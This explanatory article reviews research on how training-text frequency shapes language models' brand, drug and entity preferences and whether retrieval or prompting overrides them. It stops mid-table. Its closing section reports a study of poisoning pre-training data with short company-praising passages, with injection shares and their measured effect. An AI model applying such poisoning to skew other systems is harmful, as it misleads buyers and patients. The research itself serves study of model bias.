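# Pre-training bias in language models and whether retrieval or prompting can override it

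## What is a pre-training prior, and what would overriding it mean?

A large language model learns from its training text which companies, products, people and places are prominent and what writers say about them, and this influences its answers. *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) reproduces an exchange from May 2026 in which a user asked ChatGPT which face moisturizer was the best one to buy. ChatGPT put CeraVe Moisturizing Cream first as the safest overall pick, and mentioned that it has no fragrance and that dermatologists recommend it. CeraVe is a very well-known skincare brand, so the answer is unsurprising, and it may be a good one. But the answer alone doesn't show whether the model got the name from its training, from web pages it had just fetched, or from both.

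### Where a name in an answer comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The model produces recommendations the same way. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) tested the model underlying Tulu 3, an openly published assistant. This underlying model had not been trained to hold a conversation. Given the opening "If you want a good web browser, I recommend", it continued with Firefox in 13 of 20 tries.

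The probabilities depend on the weights and the context. The weights are billions of numbers set during training, and they normally stay fixed while people use the model. They store whatever the model retains about CeraVe, which researchers call parametric memory. The context is the text the model is given at that moment, including the user's question, the developer's instructions and any documents.

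Developers set the weights in stages. Pre-training, the first and by far the largest stage, adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next token of a huge corpus well. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model family that the Allen Institute for AI published together with its training data. It reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pre-training, followed by 100 billion tokens of more selective text and a further stretch on long documents. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant through supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), preference optimization (training on pairs of answers, one marked as better) and reinforcement learning (rewarding answers that score well). Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, count about 2.2 million fine-tuning examples and 260,000 preference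 pairs for one small Olmo 3 assistant. A finished assistant's leanings come from all these stages, so "pre-training prior" in the strict sense describes only the base model, the model before post-training. Much of the research tests finished assistants and uses the term more loosely.

In retrieval, the assistant writes a search query, a search engine returns pages, and the software copies passages from them into the context before the model answers. This doesn't change the model's weights, so retrieval adds evidence without removing anything the model learned earlier. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rank products such as SUVs from retrieved snippets. On average, 16% of the names in its rankings occurred in none of the snippets. Those names probably came from memory, but *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) points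 out that page text the researchers never logged, or a brand alias they didn't recognise, would produce the same result. A brand that does appear in a retrieved page may still have come from memory.

### The prior

The prior is the set of probabilities that a model gives to the candidate names before it sees any evidence about them in the conversation. The word comes from Bayesian statistics, where it means a degree of belief before the data arrive. (The training text was evidence too, of course. "Before" refers to the conversation.)

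With an open model a researcher can read these probabilities off directly. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, compare the distribution of answers *a* to a bare question *q* with the distribution after they put a context *c* in front of it. They define the persuasion score of the context as

persuasion = Σ p(*a* | *c*, *q*) · log [ p(*a* | *c*, *q*) / p(*a* | *q*) ], summed over all answers *a*.

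A score of zero means that the context changed nothing. In one example, the model reads the sentence "Harry hugged Voldemort" and is asked how friendly Harry Potter and Lord Voldemort are. The training text is full of their enmity, so one would expect the hug to have little effect on the answer. If Susie hugs Alia, the model has no other information about the two, so the hug should largely determine the answer.

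Closed commercial models often don't expose their full probabilities, so researchers sample the models' answers instead. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) asked six models for up to five brands in each of five product categories, 40 times over, each time in a new session without history or web search. It used the share of lists that included a brand as a proxy for that brand's prior.

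Such a measurement applies only to the prompt wording that produced it. Across the 102 models that Parikh queried, the most common answer was Nike when Parikh asked them to name a running shoe brand and Brooks when he asked them to recommend one. When the prompts requested a recommendation and then a single pick, the most common brand differed from the most commonly named one in 26 of 42 categories. A model therefore has one prior for naming shoe brands and another for recommending them.

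"Bias" in this field means a systematic lean, which may or may not be an error. A model that names CeraVe nine times in ten could reflect the volume of advertising or the judgement of dermatologists, and the count alone doesn't show which. In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) grant that established brands often have better quality control and satisfied customers, so a lean towards them may serve many buyers. Showing that a prior exists therefore doesn't settle when it deserves weight.

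### How far evidence should move it

Bayes' rule gives a standard for how much an answer ought to change. In its odds form, prior odds times the likelihood ratio equal posterior odds. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online explanation, recommends taking logarithms, which turns the multiplication into a sum and makes the strength of each piece of evidence easy to see:

log (posterior odds) = log (prior odds) + log (likelihood ratio).

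Suppose a model's prior favours brand A over brand B by 20 to 1, and treat those odds as a belief about which product is better. The model then reads a review that is five times as likely to exist if B is better than if A is. The odds for A fall to 20 ÷ 5, or 4 to 1. A second, independent review of the same strength lowers them to 0.8 to 1, and the model's answer changes to B.

| | Odds, A to B | Natural log of the odds | Probability of A |
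|---|---|---|---|
| Before any review | 20 to 1 | 3.00 | 95% |
| After one review | 4 to 1 | 1.39 | 80% |
| After two reviews | 0.8 to 1 | −0.22 | 44% |

Each independent review subtracts 1.61 from the log odds, whatever the prior was. If the second reviewer copied the first, the copy has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1. A page that is equally favorable to both products also leaves the odds unchanged, so the choice then depends only on the prior.

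In the middle row, A is still the more likely answer after one review, so a study that records only the top name would miss the review's effect. A model that samples in proportion to these odds would now name B in one answer out of five, up from one in 21.

Models need not update as Bayes' rule requires. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) compared the log-odds shifts that the rule requires with those observed in base models of up to 14 billion parameters. The shifts were mostly in the right direction but too small. Plotting observed shifts against required ones would give a slope of 1 for a perfect Bayesian, but the reported slopes run from about 0.3 to 0.48. If those slopes carried over to the example, A would lose its lead after four reviews in the most responsive model and after seven in the least responsive, instead of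 after two. These results may not hold for larger or post-trained models. The researchers also suspect that the shortfall is related to how improbable their evidence sentences were as text.

Newer models can do much better at the Bayesian calculation. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update in context, but that being able to reason at length and run code improves their updating drastically. However, their test specified the prior, and one of its two settings used invented protein classes that no model had learned about. Updating correctly from a stated prior is different from discounting an unstated bias in the model's weights.

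The odds of 20 to 1 don't show how far new evidence would move them. Someone who has seen one head in two coin tosses and someone who has seen twenty in forty should both put the chance of heads at one half, assuming they began by treating every bias of the coin as equally likely. One more head should move the first to 0.60 but the second only to 0.51. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the current prediction a belief's "content" and the number of new observations the belief is worth its "weight". In nine open models of 8 to 397 billion parameters, the weight depended heavily on the form of the evidence. A belief based on 64 tosses was worth 20 to 53 new observations when the prompt listed the tosses one by one, and 9 to 151 when it summarized them. When a reasoning step first wrote out the counts, the weight was 58 to 67 for both forms. So two models with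 identical odds on A and B may respond quite differently to the same review, and one model may respond differently to a review and to its summary.

### Three meanings of "override"

Researchers write that evidence overrides a prior, overcomes it or fails to dislodge it, and they mean at least three different things.

In the most direct form of overriding, strong evidence for B enters the context and the model answers B where it would have answered A. A Bayesian reasoner switches as soon as the likelihood ratio in favour of B exceeds the prior odds against B.

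In a more demanding sense, overriding a prior means that the brand name stops affecting the recommendation when the evidence is equal. Researchers check this with an equal-content test, which changes the brand but keeps the product description fixed. Monaco and colleagues state the criterion as "equal rank at equal content" and use "familiarity bias" for a known brand's advantage over an unfamiliar one in such a test. Bayes' rule doesn't require this neutrality. With a prior of 20 to 1 for A and identical descriptions, a perfect Bayesian recommends A every time. Failing the test therefore shows that a model has a prior, which raises concern about fairness to new sellers but doesn't prove that the model's reasoning is faulty.

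In the last sense, which applies to whole markets, overriding the prior means that popular entities lose their lead across many real questions once the model has outside evidence. This lead is called popularity bias. It depends on the model, but also on what people ask, which pages a search engine returns and which entities receive praise on those pages.

A prior can be overridden in one of these senses but not in another. In Chu and Hou's skincare experiments, which covered moisturizers, exfoliants, sunscreens and cleansers, an invented brand with better specifications beat the famous brand about 97% of the time. But the famous brand won all 670 trials in which every product had the same specifications, so the name still decided ties.

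Monaco and colleagues measured the effect of brand popularity both with page content held equal and in live answers. When they put a more popular and then a less popular real brand on the same product page, the more popular one ranked 0.05 places higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. An invented brand did worse than either. In live answers, however, a brand with ten times as many Google searches appeared in 0.87 more answers per hundred with web search off, and in 0.89 more with it on.

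A model can change its answer every time it finds strong evidence for B and still favor A overall. Suppose it would answer A from memory to 100 questions, and the search finds two good independent reviews of B for ten of them. If all ten answers change to B, A still leads by 90 to 10. A lead can also disappear while the prior stays intact. In a small retrieval test by Chu and Hou, the famous brand's recommendation rate fell to zero when the retriever passed on only five of ten products, because that brand was never among the five. When the retriever passed on all ten and there was no persuasive marketing copy, the rate returned to 100%.

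### Questions of fact and recommendations

A knowledge conflict occurs when a document contradicts what the model learned in training. In an example from Du and colleagues, a document states that the capital of Slovenia is Oz, while the model has learned that it is Ljubljana. At most one of the two can be right, and a researcher can score which one the answer follows. A page that praises a small moisturizer brand doesn't create this kind of conflict with a model that favors another brand. Both creams may be good, the better one may depend on the buyer's skin, and there is no correct answer for how much praise should move the small brand ahead.

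A recommendation also differs from a factual answer, such as the name of a capital city, in that it can list more than one name. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) notes that post-training on human preferences favours answers that offer several plausible options. New evidence may then add B to the list below A. Whether that counts as an override depends on whether the study records mentions, ranks or only the top pick.

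Evidence also works differently in the two cases. One explicit sentence from a trusted source can settle a question of fact, but a favourable sentence about a product is only a small addition to what the model has already learned about that product and its rivals, and much of this praise comes from the seller. Some recommendation experiments are closer to questions of fact. When the context lists ratings, prices and review counts for each product, a model can pick the winner by comparing numbers, and its success is weak evidence of how it would handle five web pages of general approval.

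A model's prior about which brand is popular can differ from its prior about which one to recommend. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) asked Olmo models which of two entities was more popular, and the answers closely followed how often each name occurred in the training text. But popularity is a question of fact, and a model's answer to it can't be taken as its answer about what to buy, since Parikh's models name Nike and recommend Brooks. Results about how models use documents don't automatically transfer to recommendations either. A model that accepts a false capital from one sentence of text may still recommend the same shoe after reading three reviews of a better one.

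## Which names do models favour?

When a model is given no documents, it repeatedly recommends the same few names. Most are well known, but they aren't always the best sellers, and some very large brands never appear. Researchers have found this pattern in both medicines and consumer brands. Whether it counts as a bias towards popular names depends largely on how they measure popularity.

### Medicines with the same active ingredient

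Medicines are a useful test because several approved products often contain the same active ingredient. These are the original brand and its generics, which are cheaper versions that other companies may sell once the patent has expired. If a model strongly favours one of these products, better medical quality is unlikely to be the reason.

In October 2026 a team led by Daiju Ueda of Osaka Metropolitan University published a large test of this kind in *Nature Health*. *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) describes the design. The researchers wrote more than 177,000 fictional patient scenarios, covering 123 disease-drug combinations and varying the patient's demographic and socioeconomic details. Each scenario specified the disease and the active ingredient, so the model only had to pick a product. The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's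 Claude Sonnet 4.6, Meta's Llama 4 and two Google models, Gemini 3.1 Flash and the medical model MedGemma. They asked each model for three products, according to the Italian news report *Intelligenza artificiale e farmaci, i chatbot consigliano quelli più costosi* (Pace, 2026).

JST, the Japanese agency that supported the work, reports the main result in its press release *AIモデルによる薬剤推奨は特定製品に集中* (2026). Across about 880,000 answers, a single product received on average 97.5% of the first choices for each combination of disease and ingredient. An average of 5.5 approved products contained each ingredient, so an even spread would have given each product about 18%. The patient's details can hardly have affected the first choice, even though a low income would give a doctor reason to look for a cheaper product.

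The 97.5% figure measures concentration, so a model that always put the same generic first would score just as high. The evidence for a lean towards famous brands is that the models tended to pick original brands over generics. Ueda also told reporters that most of the recommended drugs were brand-name products with high visibility in Google searches and their own Wikipedia pages. The question may have contributed to this, since most generics in the US go by the name of their ingredient and a request for a specific product may invite a brand name.

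The models' choices also differed from those of doctors. According to 24 Канал's *Будьте обережні з порадами чат-ботів, бо ШІ, здається, хоче, щоб ви платили*, a Ukrainian news report, 29.7% of answers matched real prescribing, and the models chose the most expensive option in 74.5%. Pace reports that the models tended to overlook both recently approved medicines and those that doctors prescribe most often, and that some of their suggestions were no longer on the market. The models therefore favoured popular products only if popularity means prominence on Google and Wikipedia rather than number of prescriptions.

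The researchers also simulated how costs would change if the models' choices replaced the products that doctors actually prescribed. Annual pharmacy acquisition costs, which are what pharmacies pay for the drugs, rose by $55.6 million. Wanjek puts the increase at roughly eleven times the original total, which would make that total about $5 million. Pace gives the same dollar figure but calls it an increase of over 1%, which would imply an original total of around $5 billion. JST describes the possible increase as marked, which fits Wanjek's version better, and Pace's percentage may be a slip for 1,100%. The simulation assumes that everyone follows the model's choice, but US pharmacists can often replace a prescribed brand with a generic, so the real effect would probably be smaller.

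When the researchers told the models to prioritise cheaper or generic products, the recommendations moved somewhat in that direction, but Wanjek notes that they stayed concentrated on a limited set. That isn't surprising, because a request for a generic rules out the original brand but doesn't specify which company's generic to choose, and the model may favour one of those just as strongly.

### Consumer brands

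*Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* used lists of competing brands to identify which ones models left out of their recommendations. The brands came mainly from market data, with others added from trial runs. The study tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, plus a smaller model from each of the three companies. The prompt began with a sentence such as "I am looking for a cordless drill", and each product category produced 240 recommendation lists of up to five brands.

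In three of the five categories, the same five brands filled the lists almost every time:

| Category | In every list | In no list |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless drills | DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch, Ryobi | Craftsman, Black+Decker |
| Cat food | Purina, Royal Canin, Hill's, Blue Buffalo, IAMS | Freshpet |
| Boat cruises | Royal Caribbean, Carnival, Viking, Norwegian, Princess | Virgin Voyages, Regent Seven Seas |

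For cruises, "every" must be rounded, since Disney Cruise Line appeared in a few lists. Braun and Philips never appeared among the coffee makers, and L.L.Bean, Eddie Bauer and REI Co-op never appeared among the hiking jackets.

The researchers conclude that even large, established brands can be effectively absent from AI recommendations. But the limit of five names per list explains some of these absences. If the same five drill brands fill every list, a sixth brand scores zero whether the model ranks it just below Ryobi or learned almost nothing about it in training. The five brands listed instead of Craftsman are also large and established, so its absence doesn't show that the models favour obscure names.

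To test for popularity bias more directly, the researchers compared each brand's position in the lists with its salience, a measure by the market research firm Kantar of how readily a brand comes to mind. They scored position by mean reciprocal rank. A brand gets 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, and 0 if it is absent, and the score is the average over all *n* lists:

MRR = (1/*n*) · Σ 1/rank.

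Among the cruise lines, Carnival (salience 177) and Royal Caribbean (162) had the highest salience and were also near the top in MRR. But Viking also did well on MRR with a salience of only 70, while Disney Cruise Line had a salience of 111 and an MRR of just 0.015. The other four categories showed little systematic relationship between salience and MRR. For drills and hiking jackets, but not in the other categories, the models seemed to lean towards premium brands, favouring Milwaukee and Arc'teryx, for instance, over mass-market names such as Black+Decker and Eddie Bauer.

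The researchers call this very limited evidence of popularity bias, but Kantar mostly tracks the leading brands in each category, so the comparison is largely among famous brands. It can show that the most famous brand doesn't always beat the fifth most famous, but not that a little-known brand would do as well as either.

### What counts as popular

The same experiment found a much clearer link with another kind of popularity, brand visibility. The researchers measured it by advertising spending, press mentions, online conversation, Google search interest and views of the brand's Wikipedia page. All five correlated positively with the brand's prominence in the models' lists. For search interest, the correlation was 0.63 after they transformed both measures to reduce the influence of extreme values.

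It is harder to tell which of the five measures matters most, because brands that score high on one tend to score high on the others. A single common factor accounts for about 58% of the variation in the five measures. In several regressions on 82 brands, search interest was always the strongest predictor. Press mentions ranked second in the ordinary regression, but online conversation ranked second in the versions that shrink unreliable coefficients towards zero. Advertising spending and Wikipedia views added little once the model included the other measures.

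Search interest is a reasonable measure of popularity, and Monaco and colleagues use it as theirs. By their definition, the link between searches and recommendations would count as popularity bias. The finding of "very limited" bias is therefore about salience, and a researcher with only the search data could have reported the opposite from the same lists.

Searches may predict the models' choices better than salience does because the search data are more specific and more recent. The researchers counted searches for the brand together with the product, whereas salience reflects general fame. L.L.Bean, for example, can be a famous retailer without being the name people type when they want a hiking jacket. The search data cover the year up to May 2026, while Kantar's salience figures date from September 2022 for drills and July 2025 for cat food. The market shares, which the researchers used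 only to identify competitors, are older still in some categories, and those for drills come from a survey in late 2017.

These findings don't show that searches cause recommendations, and the researchers don't claim that they do. Consumer interest in a brand could increase both searches for it and the amount of text about it that models learn from. By 2026, recommendations could even be causing searches, since people may look up a brand after a chatbot names it. The same doubt applies to the drug study's link with Google visibility and Wikipedia pages.

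A study's result also depends on what it counts. Suppose one brand comes fourth in every list, and another comes first in a quarter of the lists and is absent from the rest. The brand that is always fourth gets more mentions, but the other gets more first places.

| | Share of lists that include it | Share of first places | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fourth | 100% | 0% | 0.25 |
| First in a quarter of lists, otherwise absent | 25% | 25% | 0.25 |

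Counting mentions would suggest that the model strongly favours the brand in fourth place. Counting first choices would suggest that the model never picks it, and MRR would score the two brands equally. Among real brands, DeWalt and Ryobi both appeared in every list of drills, but DeWalt consistently ranked highest. The 97.5% from the drug study is a share of first choices, so generics may still have often come second or third. It also isn't comparable to Ryobi's 100%, which counts any place in a list of five.

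A preference for Arc'teryx is weaker evidence of a mistake than a preference for an expensive brand of a drug that has a cheap generic. In the drug study the ingredient was already fixed, so the models were choosing among versions of much the same thing. Someone who wants a hiking jacket could sensibly buy a cheap one or an expensive one, and a premium brand may be a better product.

In both studies, the models' answers were heavily concentrated on a few names, which tended to be prominent online. Neither result supports a general rule that models favour big brands. A product can sell in large numbers and still be named less often than one that people search for more, as happened with the most prescribed drugs.

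### How the question changes the names

The lists of drills and jackets came from prompts that only asked for a product. A second experiment in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* used prompts that described a buyer's needs without naming any brand. In one, a teacher who takes students on outdoor trips wanted a tough, affordable jacket that is "practical, not trendy". The experiment tracked two brands that had never appeared before, Craftsman and L.L.Bean, each across 20 prompts, six models and two repetitions.

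Craftsman now appeared in 85 of the 240 lists (35.4%), usually around third place. L.L.Bean appeared in only 13 (5.4%), but tended to be near the top of those. The researchers describe these prompts in one passage as part of a general set of 100 and in another as written specially for the two brands. If they were written for the brands, the percentages probably overstate how often ordinary buyers would hear of Craftsman or L.L.Bean.

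When the researchers put language from the companies' own marketing into the prompts, Craftsman appeared in 81.3% of the lists and L.L.Bean in 88.5%. Such prompts nearly give the answer away, and few shoppers would write them. But the results show that a brand can be missing from the first lists even when the model has information about it, because the bare request makes other names more probable.

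*Global is Good, Local is Bad?* (Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and Kim, 2024), an early study of brand bias, tested GPT-4o and three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. In the first experiment, the models filled in blanks in sentences. Some sentences described shoes from "Nike (a global brand)", and the model chose between "fashionable", "unfashionable" and "alright". Others said the shoes were unfashionable, and the model chose the brand. All four models linked global brands with positive words and local brands with negative ones. The strength of the link ranged from 0.04 to 0.49, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. A mention of the buyer's country can also change a model's preference.

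These prompts labelled each brand as global or local, and the labels seem to account for much of the association. When the researchers removed the names and left only "global brand" and "local brand", GPT-4o's association rose from 0.14 to 0.39 in the first direction and from 0.06 to 0.57 in the second. So the experiment shows a preference for global brands as a group more than for Nike over Jmofs, a Nigerian shoe brand that the models may have had little information about.

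In another experiment, the user was choosing gifts for two friends, one in a rich country and one in a poor country. GPT-4o suggested a luxury brand 98.9% of the time for the friend in the rich country and 2.0% for the friend in the poor country. The other models showed the same tendency. The prompt explicitly allowed the same choice for both friends, but mentioning the two countries together may have encouraged the models to treat them differently.

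The preference for global brands often reversed when the user came from a particular country and was buying for themselves. Kamruzzaman and colleagues offered the models a global brand and a local brand at the same price, for 193 home countries and four types of product. Llama chose the local brand 85% of the time, Mistral 76% and GPT-4o 75%, but Gemma only 23%. GPT-4o chose the local brand at least about 99% of the time for shoes, clothing and drinks, but chose the global brand 98% of the time for electronics. The options were again labelled only "a global brand" and "a local brand", so a model that advises a Nigerian buyer to choose local shoes might still recommend Nike if asked to name a brand.

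## Does the preference follow how often a name appears in the training text?

The names that models recommend tend to be prominent online. One explanation is that models favor these names because they occur often in the training text. Most developers keep their training text private, so researchers long had to estimate a name's frequency from substitutes such as Wikipedia, which makes up only a small part of that text. The training text of the OLMo models is public, so anyone with enough storage can count the names directly.

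Counting how often names appear in a large training corpus is itself a technical problem. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that searching an 11-terabyte OLMo corpus for 100 names took 20 hours with an ordinary text search and 20 minutes with a compressed index of the whole corpus.

### Counting 2,000 names

Mozafari and colleagues indexed the 7.4 trillion tokens of text used to train two assistants, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3.1 32B. From Wikidata, a public database of entities, they randomly drew 5,000 entities of each of five types: people, places, organizations, works of art and products. Many entities have several names, some of them too ambiguous to count. "Us" is listed as an alias of the United States, for example, but it would also match the pronoun. The researchers had GPT-4.1 discard ambiguous aliases, then counted how often each entity's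 name and remaining aliases appeared in the text. They kept the 200 rarest and 200 most common entities of each type, 2,000 in all.

They asked the models about popularity in two ways. The direct prompt requested a score from 0 to 1,000, and the researchers averaged three answers. The pairwise prompt gave two entities and asked which was more popular, with a brief justification, and the majority of three answers decided the winner. They turned these results into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each entity a positive strength *s* and assumes that

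P(A beats B) = *s*<sub>A</sub> / (*s*<sub>A</sub> + *s*<sub>B</sub>).

Suppose three entities meet in 30 comparisons per pair. Strengths of 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C reproduce the following results exactly:

| Pair | Result | Probability from the strengths |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 20 of 30 | 4 / (4 + 2) = 67% |
| B against C | B wins 20 of 30 | 2 / (2 + 1) = 67% |
| A against C | A wins 24 of 30 | 4 / (4 + 1) = 80% |

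Only the ratios matter, so 8, 4 and 2 would work equally well. Real results rarely fit exactly, so the software searches for the strengths that make the observed results most probable. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, no set of strengths can reproduce all three results. When every pair meets equally often, ranking entities by strength gives the same order as counting their wins.

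The researchers compared the resulting rankings with the ranking by frequency, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. These are the averages over the five types:

| | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3.1 32B |
|---|---|---|
| All entities, direct scores | 0.614 | 0.753 |
| All entities, pairwise | 0.737 | 0.795 |
| Commonest 200 of each type, pairwise | 0.450 | 0.509 |
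| Rarest 200 of each type, pairwise | 0.283 | 0.308 |

The larger model's answers followed frequency more closely than the smaller model's, and pairwise answers followed it more closely than direct scores did. Products had the lowest overall pairwise correlation of the five types in both models, at 0.645 and 0.722.

### How much the correlation shows

The overall correlation of 0.795 depends heavily on the choice of entities. A model that could tell common names from rare ones, but ordered the names within each group at random, would still have a correlation with frequency of about 0.75, because three quarters of the variation in rank lies between the two groups. Most of the overall correlation could therefore come from a coarse distinction, such as recognizing that France is better known than a village with a handful of mentions.

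Within each group, the correlation between preference and name frequency is moderate for common names and weak for rare ones. These correlations may understate the link, since a correlation usually falls when the range of values is narrow. A fairer test would include the 4,600 entities of each type between the two extremes, which the sample leaves out.

Mozafari and colleagues also conclude that the models' judgments follow frequency in the training text more closely than they follow real popularity, as measured by Wikipedia page views. Their published correlations don't test this directly. The larger model's pairwise judgments correlate with frequency at 0.795, and page views correlate with frequency at 0.755, but they report no correlation between the judgments and page views. People write more about popular things, so a model that judged real popularity accurately would also match the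 frequency counts. Separating the two explanations would require entities that are equally popular but have very different numbers of mentions.

All of these correlations also concern judgments of popularity, which can differ from recommendations.

### Which names and facts come out

In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) used a test closer to how a model names things in an open answer. They gave the base model OLMo-7B openings such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat" and collected 300 continuations for each of 110 cultures, then did the same for clothing. They also searched the training text for documents that connected each dish or garment with a particular culture.

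The more documents mentioned a culture, the more dishes the model produced that were specifically linked to that culture in the training text. The Spearman correlation was 0.670 for food and 0.540 for clothing. The method may explain part of this correlation, because a dish counted as specific to a culture only if that culture stood out in the documents about the dish. That is harder for a culture that few documents mention.

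Items that the model produced for at least half of the cultures, such as jeans, shirts, rice and chicken, made up 91% of the clothing answers and 79% of the food answers. Almost all of these garments appeared at least 1,000 times as often in the training text as the culture-specific ones. Such answers aren't necessarily errors, since "a shirt" may be a sensible guess about what a stranger is wearing. But they suggest that the model can give very common names in place of specific ones it has also learned.

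Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separated storing a fact from recalling it. They used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, for example that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A fact counted as stored if the model could supply the missing name after reading the Wikipedia text that leads up to it. It counted as recalled if the model could answer four questions without that text, two asking where Oasis first played and two asking which band first played there. The researchers compared facts from the most viewed fifth of the pages with facts from the least viewed fifth. The results for GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, were:

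| | Popular pages | Rarely viewed pages | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 98.4% | 90.7% | 7.7 |
| Stored facts recalled at once | 77.8% | 52.9% | 24.9 |
| Stored facts recalled with reasoning allowed | 93.8% | 79.3% | 14.5 |

So GPT-5 had stored most of the rare facts but often failed to produce them when asked. This fits the case of Craftsman, which was missing from the lists of drills until the prompt described a buyer's needs. But the scoring rule may exaggerate the gap between storage and recall, because a fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on either of two tasks, and as recalled only if all four answers were right. A model that answered each question correctly 94% of the time for popular facts and 85% for rare ones would get all four right 78% and 52% of the time, assuming its errors were independent. Page views are also only a stand-in for frequency in the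 training text, which OpenAI doesn't publish.

A model's answer about a single fact can even depend on whether the more common name comes first. In an example from He and colleagues, an OLMo 2 model accepted that the footballer Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, but rejected the statement that Raul has a sibling named Diego. The researchers tested this with relations that hold in both directions, pairing names that occur at least 100,000 times in the training text with names that occur at most 1,000 times. When they asked OLMo 2 32B whether two people were married, it answered yes for 70.9% of 1,005 true pairs with the common name first, and for 45.0% of the same pairs with the rare name first. The order made no significant difference when both names were common. It also made no significant difference for neighbouring places when one name was rare, but the model accepted only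 about 14% of those facts in either order.

The two questions about a couple have the same answer, so the gap can't come from one fact being harder than another. He et al. suspect that common names appear more often as the subject of a sentence, which makes the model better at continuing from them, but they didn't test this. The accuracies were also measured only on true statements, so a model that tends to answer yes whenever a famous name comes first would produce the same pattern, even if the order of the names didn't affect how well it recalls the fact.

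### When the count is wrong

These studies count strings of letters, and a string isn't always a mention of the entity. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, found this problem while investigating why models handle Western names better than Arab ones in Arabic text. They asked models to pick out the name of a place, person, food or drink from a passage. Accuracy was generally best for names with about 1,000 to 100,000 occurrences, and lower both for very rare names and for those with more than a million.

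Many of those very frequent names are also ordinary Arabic words. The dish name makloube, for example, also means "flipped". Among frequently mentioned Arab places, the largest models reached barely 70% accuracy when the name had another meaning, while most models came close to 90% when it didn't. The names have no second meaning in English translations of the same passages, and there Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy gap between Western and Arab places shrank from 15 points to about one. So some of the apparent preference for Western culture is difficulty with ambiguous words, which more Arabic text wouldn't necessarily remove. The name counts come from a public web corpus because the models' developers don't publish their own.

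False matches could also distort counts of brand names. Mozafari and colleagues filtered ambiguous aliases, but if a brand's main name is a common word, such as Apple or Tide, the count could still include ordinary uses of that word.

### Changing the training text

A famous company is mentioned more often than an obscure one, but it may also have better products and kinder reviews. To show that frequency itself affects the model's preference, researchers have to change how often a name appears in the training text, retrain the model and compare the results.

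In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) repeated short stretches of the training of OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, with some of the documents replaced. Before each repeat, they selected facts like "Paris is the capital of France" that the model had first got right at the end of the original stretch.

Replacing every document that contained both names in a fact lowered accuracy, but it stayed 31 to 67 points above the score for always giving the most common answer. Replacing every document that contained either name stopped the learning completely. Answers about other facts hardly changed, even though this second replacement affected 17% to 44% of all documents. When the researchers moved documents with both names earlier in training, the models learned more of the facts early. Text about an entity therefore causes a model to learn facts about it, which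 is not the same as preferring it, and documents that mention only one of the two names seem to contribute to this learning.

In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed how often names appeared in the training text. They trained small models, with 163 million parameters, to answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. France is much smaller but has about 212 million mentions in OLMo 2's training text, against 67 million for Brazil, so a model that picks the more frequent name gets this wrong. Early in training, frequency was the best predictor of the models' choices. Later, they favoured a name for its position in the question, first or last. The models learned to pick the larger country only if the training text included enough practice sentences for the task.

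The researchers then selected the natural text so that all countries appeared about equally often. The models' early preference for frequent names became much weaker, and it nearly vanished when the researchers also balanced the practice sentences. This is the most direct evidence that unequal frequencies cause a model to favour common names. With ordinary, unequal text, the preference faded during training but never disappeared, and the models remained more accurate when the right answer was the more frequent name.

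Balancing the text meant dropping many documents about countries such as the United States. This also changed the text's topics, which may have contributed to the result. The researchers couldn't repeat the experiment on a large model because it would be very expensive, but they found the same early habit in copies of OLMo 2 32B saved during training. In the earliest copy, frequency was the best predictor in 15 of 18 versions of the task, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller value, where picking the more frequent name is usually wrong.

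Questions about area have correct answers, and training on them eventually removed most of the preference for frequent names. Recommendations have no correct answer to learn from, so the preference might last longer in them, but Chan and colleagues tested only factual comparisons.

The closest experiments on brands changed the content of the text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models from scratch on web text mixed with short passages that praised one company over a rival, such as Citroen over Renault or Boeing over Airbus. They then took new sentences favouring the first company and measured how often the model found them more probable than the same sentences with the names swapped. For the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the results were:

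| Share of training text that praised the company | Base model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

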